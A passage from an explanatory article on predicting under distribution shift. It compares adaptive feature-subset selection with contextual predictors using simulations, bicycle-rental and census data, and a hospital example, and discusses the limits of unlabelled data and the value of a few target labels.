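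3. Use the outcomes to measure every predictor's error in every training environment.
4. Learn a rule that maps the summary to a subset, choosing the rule whose selected predictors have the lowest average error.
5. In the new environment, compute the summary from the unlabelled features and use the predictor that the rule selects.

Step 4 uses the errors of all the subsets, not just which one is best, so confusing two nearly tied subsets does little harm. The rule can also return weights, and the final prediction is then a weighted average of the subset predictors' outputs.

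Zuo and Wang tested the algorithm on the running example, with 20 training environments for each of the three changes and 100 cases in each environment. The rule was a decision tree with at most two levels of splits. Its average squared error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using {A, Z} and 3.38 for always using {A}. The risk formulas give an error of about 2.09 for picking the better of these two predictors in every test environment, so the tree chose almost as well as possible.

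The result depends on which summary of the unlabelled data is used. The correlation between A and Z was nearly enough by itself, with an error of 2.14. The standard deviation of A alone gave an error of 2.36, worse than never adapting. Noisy training data can also make the rule perform poorly. With only five cases per environment and the standard deviation of the outcome noise raised to ten times its usual value during training, adaptive selection had an error of 3.96, against 3.34 for always keeping Z.

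### What the guarantee requires

A finite-sample bound limits how much worse the learned rule can be than the best rule in the class the algorithm searches. It requires that the training environments and the new one be independent draws from the same population of environments, and that the squared errors have an upper limit, though weaker conditions could replace that limit. For simplicity, the proof assumes every environment has the same number of cases. The analyst doesn't need to know which features are causes.

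The bound is tighter with more environments, more cases in each, and fewer and simpler candidate subsets and rules. It is still loose at realistic sizes. With 60 environments and 95% confidence, the term that depends only on those two numbers is by itself 32% of the largest possible squared error. The theorem helps us understand why a simple rule is easier to learn, but the bound is too loose to certify a rule learned from a few dozen hospitals.

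The assumption that hospitals are drawn from the same population is also strong, and it fails for a hospital with an entirely new kind of change. Even the best available rule may be poor if the summary leaves out relevant information.

### Changing the subset or changing every coefficient

A contextual predictor uses the same summary more freely. If x contains the features and s the summary of the environment, the linear version is

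f(x, s) = a + bᵀx + cᵀs + xᵀBs.

The matrix B lets the coefficient on every feature vary with the environment, which helps when a proxy gradually becomes less reliable. If the extra noise on Z has variance q, the best predictor is A + (A + Z)/(2 + q), so the weight on A + Z should fall smoothly as q rises. Adaptive selection allows only the source-fitted weight of 1/2 or a weight of zero. The loss from this restriction is greatest at q = 2, where both choices have a risk of 2 and the best weight would give 1.75.

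Contextual prediction is more flexible than adaptive selection, but it requires estimating much more. With A and Z, the summary has three numbers (two standard deviations and a correlation) and the contextual predictor has 12 coefficients. If the analyst adds eight irrelevant features, the summary grows to 55 numbers and the predictor to 616 coefficients, all of which the analyst must learn from 60 environments. Contextual prediction must also extrapolate when the new environment's summary lies outside the range seen in training, whereas adaptive selection always uses predictors fitted to the pooled data.

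The simulations show both effects. The table gives average squared errors in the test environments, where the changes had a strength of up to 4.

| Training data | Adaptive selection | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference setting | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Four irrelevant features | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Eight irrelevant features | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts up to strength 2 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No training shifts | 2.42 | 3.45 |

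The contextual predictor has lower error than adaptive selection when there are few features and the training environments cover the changes to come. With five irrelevant features, adaptive selection has lower error. It also does better in the last row, but there its error only equals that of always using {A, Z}. None of its training environments was one where using Z hurt accuracy, so it could not learn when to drop Z.

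### Bicycles and incomes

The first application uses 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Each day is an environment, and the features are temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Zuo and Wang split the 730 usable days into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block in turn.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
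| Adaptive selection | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set in any of the five rounds, so it predicted the same value for every hour. Requiring strict invariance lost by far the most accuracy of the policies here. With the selected setting, anchor regression was equivalent to ordinary least squares.

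Adaptive selection had 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had 13% less. The contextual predictor had little to estimate and little need to extrapolate, because there were only four features and hundreds of training days. It may also have benefited from the term cᵀs, which uses the day's average weather as an additional input and may improve the prediction even if no relationship changes from day to day. Cross-validation always chose the version of adaptive selection that averages the subset predictors over the one that picks a single subset, which also suggests that keeping or dropping a feature entirely was too coarse a choice for these data.

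Both methods need a batch of cases before they can predict. Someone forecasting rentals at nine in the morning would not yet have weather data for the whole day, so they would have to rely on a weather forecast.

The second application predicts the logarithm of income from 1.66 million census records, treating each state and Puerto Rico as an environment. Categories such as occupation expand into 590 columns, far too many to search over subsets, so a neural network learns the summary and gives each column a weight between 0 and 1. The errors were 0.6134 for the contextual predictor, 0.6140 for adaptive selection, 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are too small to favour any method, because the average error varied by about 0.02 between groups of test states.

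The difference was much larger when a fixed summary of averages, standard deviations and category shares replaced the learned one. Adaptive selection's error barely changed, at 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's rose to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary lies far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska was not the only failure, since the contextual predictor's error still averaged about 0.72 over the other 50 environments. An analyst who can't check the predictions against outcomes has good reason to prefer a method that can't make such large errors.

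### Two hospitals with identical features

No method that relies on unlabelled features can always choose correctly. Consider two new hospitals in the running example. At the first, the patients' hidden state U has extra noise of variance 4. At the second, the laboratory machine adds extra noise of variance 4 to Z.

Since Z = U − A + noise, either change raises the variance of Z from 3 to 7. The variance of A stays at 1 and the covariance of A and Z stays at −1. All the variables are normal with mean zero, so these three numbers determine the joint distribution of the features. The unlabelled data from the two hospitals therefore have the same distribution, and the analyst cannot tell the hospitals apart by collecting unlabelled data from more patients.

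The source-fitted predictors have different risks, however:

| Hospital | Risk with {A} | Risk with {A, Z} | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U varies more | 6 | 2.5 | keep Z |
| Z is noisier | 2 | 2.5 | drop Z |

A rule that uses only the features must make the same choice about Z at both hospitals, so it is wrong at one of them. If the rule is random, it keeps Z with the same probability at both. When Zuo and Wang simulated this pair of changes, adaptive selection had an error between those of the two fixed predictors, as the argument implies.

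Contextual prediction has the same problem. In predictors of the form A + w(A + Z), the best weight is 5/6 at the first hospital and 1/6 at the second. If the analyst considers the two equally likely, the best prediction is the average of the two predictions, which gives a weight of 1/2, the same weight the analyst started with. The analyst therefore has no reason to change the predictor, even though the variance of Z has more than doubled.

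Shifts in the mean cause the same ambiguity. If Z averages 2 higher at a new hospital, the patients may be sicker or the machine may read too high. The risks are again 6 and 2.5 in the first case and 2 and 2.5 in the second.

Zuo and Wang prove that in linear causal models, the features' means and covariances determine which subset of features is best, provided one condition holds. The condition is that any two changes with the same effect on those means and covariances also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and its covariances with the features. It can fail only through a hidden cause, because a change in an observed feature is visible in that feature itself.

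An analyst can sometimes tell which explanation is right without outcomes by taking extra measurements. If the hospital runs the laboratory test twice on each patient, the two readings will differ more if the machine is noisier, but not if the patients vary more. Repeating the test doesn't help when the machine reads too high by a constant amount, since both readings shift together. The hospital would then need a second machine or a reference sample.

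In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) prove a similar limit for classifiers. Suppose one set of features predicts perfectly in both environments, while another works equally well on the source but fails on the target. Unlabelled target data may rule out the second set if its values there are unlike any in the source. If they resemble source values, every learning method fails on some labelling of the target that is consistent with all the available data.

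### Relearning the unstable features

Adaptive selection keeps or drops a proxy but never learns its new meaning. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, try to relearn it, for outcomes that fall into classes. They first train a calibrated classifier on stable (that is, invariant) features. In the new environment, this classifier's predictions supply provisional labels, and a second model learns to predict those labels from the unstable features. (The pseudolabels in MC-PseudoLabel, by contrast, come from true outcomes in the training data.)

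The provisional labels contain many errors, so the method corrects for them. Let r₁ be the share of true positives that receive a positive label and r₀ the share of true negatives that receive a negative one. The analyst can estimate both from the stable classifier's probabilities. Among cases with the same unstable features,

true positive rate = (labelled positive rate + r₀ − 1)/(r₀ + r₁ − 1).

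In one of their simulations, half the outcomes are positive, and a stable feature matches the outcome 75% of the time in every environment. An unstable feature matches it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

The method draws each label at random with the stable classifier's probability, so a label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. In the test environment, 40% of the cases with a positive unstable feature receive a positive label. The formula corrects this to (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, which is the true rate. The method can therefore adjust to the reversal in the feature's association with the label without using any outcomes from that environment. It then combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the overall rate.

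This raised accuracy from 74.7% with the stable feature alone to 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. Pooled training, which relied on the unstable feature, scored 9.9%. A weak stable classifier can therefore be used to train a much better one, but this requires plenty of unlabelled data because dividing by 0.25 multiplies any sampling error in the labelled rate by four.

The gains on real images were smaller. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added two to three percentage points. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned.

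The correction assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent among cases with the same outcome. Otherwise, the labelling errors may depend on the unstable features. In an example from Eastwood and colleagues, two features are independent coin flips. The outcome occurs in one environment when both are heads, and in another when the first is heads and the second is tails. The features have the same distribution in both environments, and the first predicts the outcome equally well in each, but heads on the second makes the outcome more likely in one environment and less likely in the other. In one of their simulations, the method still reached 88.6% accuracy when the assumption was violated, possibly because the violation was mild in the test environment.

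The assumption is plausible when the stable features cause the outcome and the unstable ones are its effects. For example, age and genes might predict diabetes stably, while blood sugar is a consequence of the disease. The assumption fails in the running example, where A and U both cause Y, so among patients with the same Y, those with a higher A tend to have a lower U. Provisional labels based on A would also contain no information about U, so they couldn't distinguish the two hospitals with identical features.

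The method also needs a stable predictor to begin with. In the bicycle data, invariant causal prediction found nothing that could serve as one.

### What a few outcomes add

When unlabelled data can't show which predictor to use, outcomes for a few new patients can. Suppose an analyst at one of the two identical-looking hospitals obtains 20 outcomes and keeps whichever source-fitted predictor has the lower error on them. If U varies more, the analyst will almost never choose the wrong predictor. If Z is noisier, the analyst will choose wrongly about a quarter of the time, but that mistake raises the risk by only 0.5, whereas choosing wrongly when U varies more would raise it by 3.5.

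The analyst can use the 20 outcomes to refit the single weight w in A + w(A + Z). The expected risk is then 1.94 at either hospital, lower than that of both source-fitted predictors. Refitting the weights on A and Z separately gives an expected risk of 2.05, because the analyst has to estimate two weights instead of one.

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, prove that for linear models in which the outcome causes the features, the number of target labels needed grows with the number of directions in which the environment has changed, not with the number of features. The result requires plenty of source data. For one kind of shift, it also uses unlabelled target data to find the directions, so labels are needed only to estimate how far to move along them.

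If the kind of shift is unknown, Ha and Chen suggest preparing several adapted predictors and choosing among them with a small labelled validation set. The penalty for comparing more candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number, so an analyst could include predictors at many levels of information.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used census data to measure how much a few labels help. They trained neural networks in one state to predict who had public health insurance, then applied them in another. Fine-tuning on 32 labelled people from the new state improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs where the original model was least reliable. Choosing the networks' settings took another 32 labels, for a total of 64.

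With enough local outcomes, the outside data stop being useful. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. It was best to use a model trained on outside data unchanged when there were very few local patients, to refit it when there were more, and to train on local data alone when there were many. The boundaries depend on how unusual the hospital is. At a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted a measure of kidney function as well as one trained on all the outside data.
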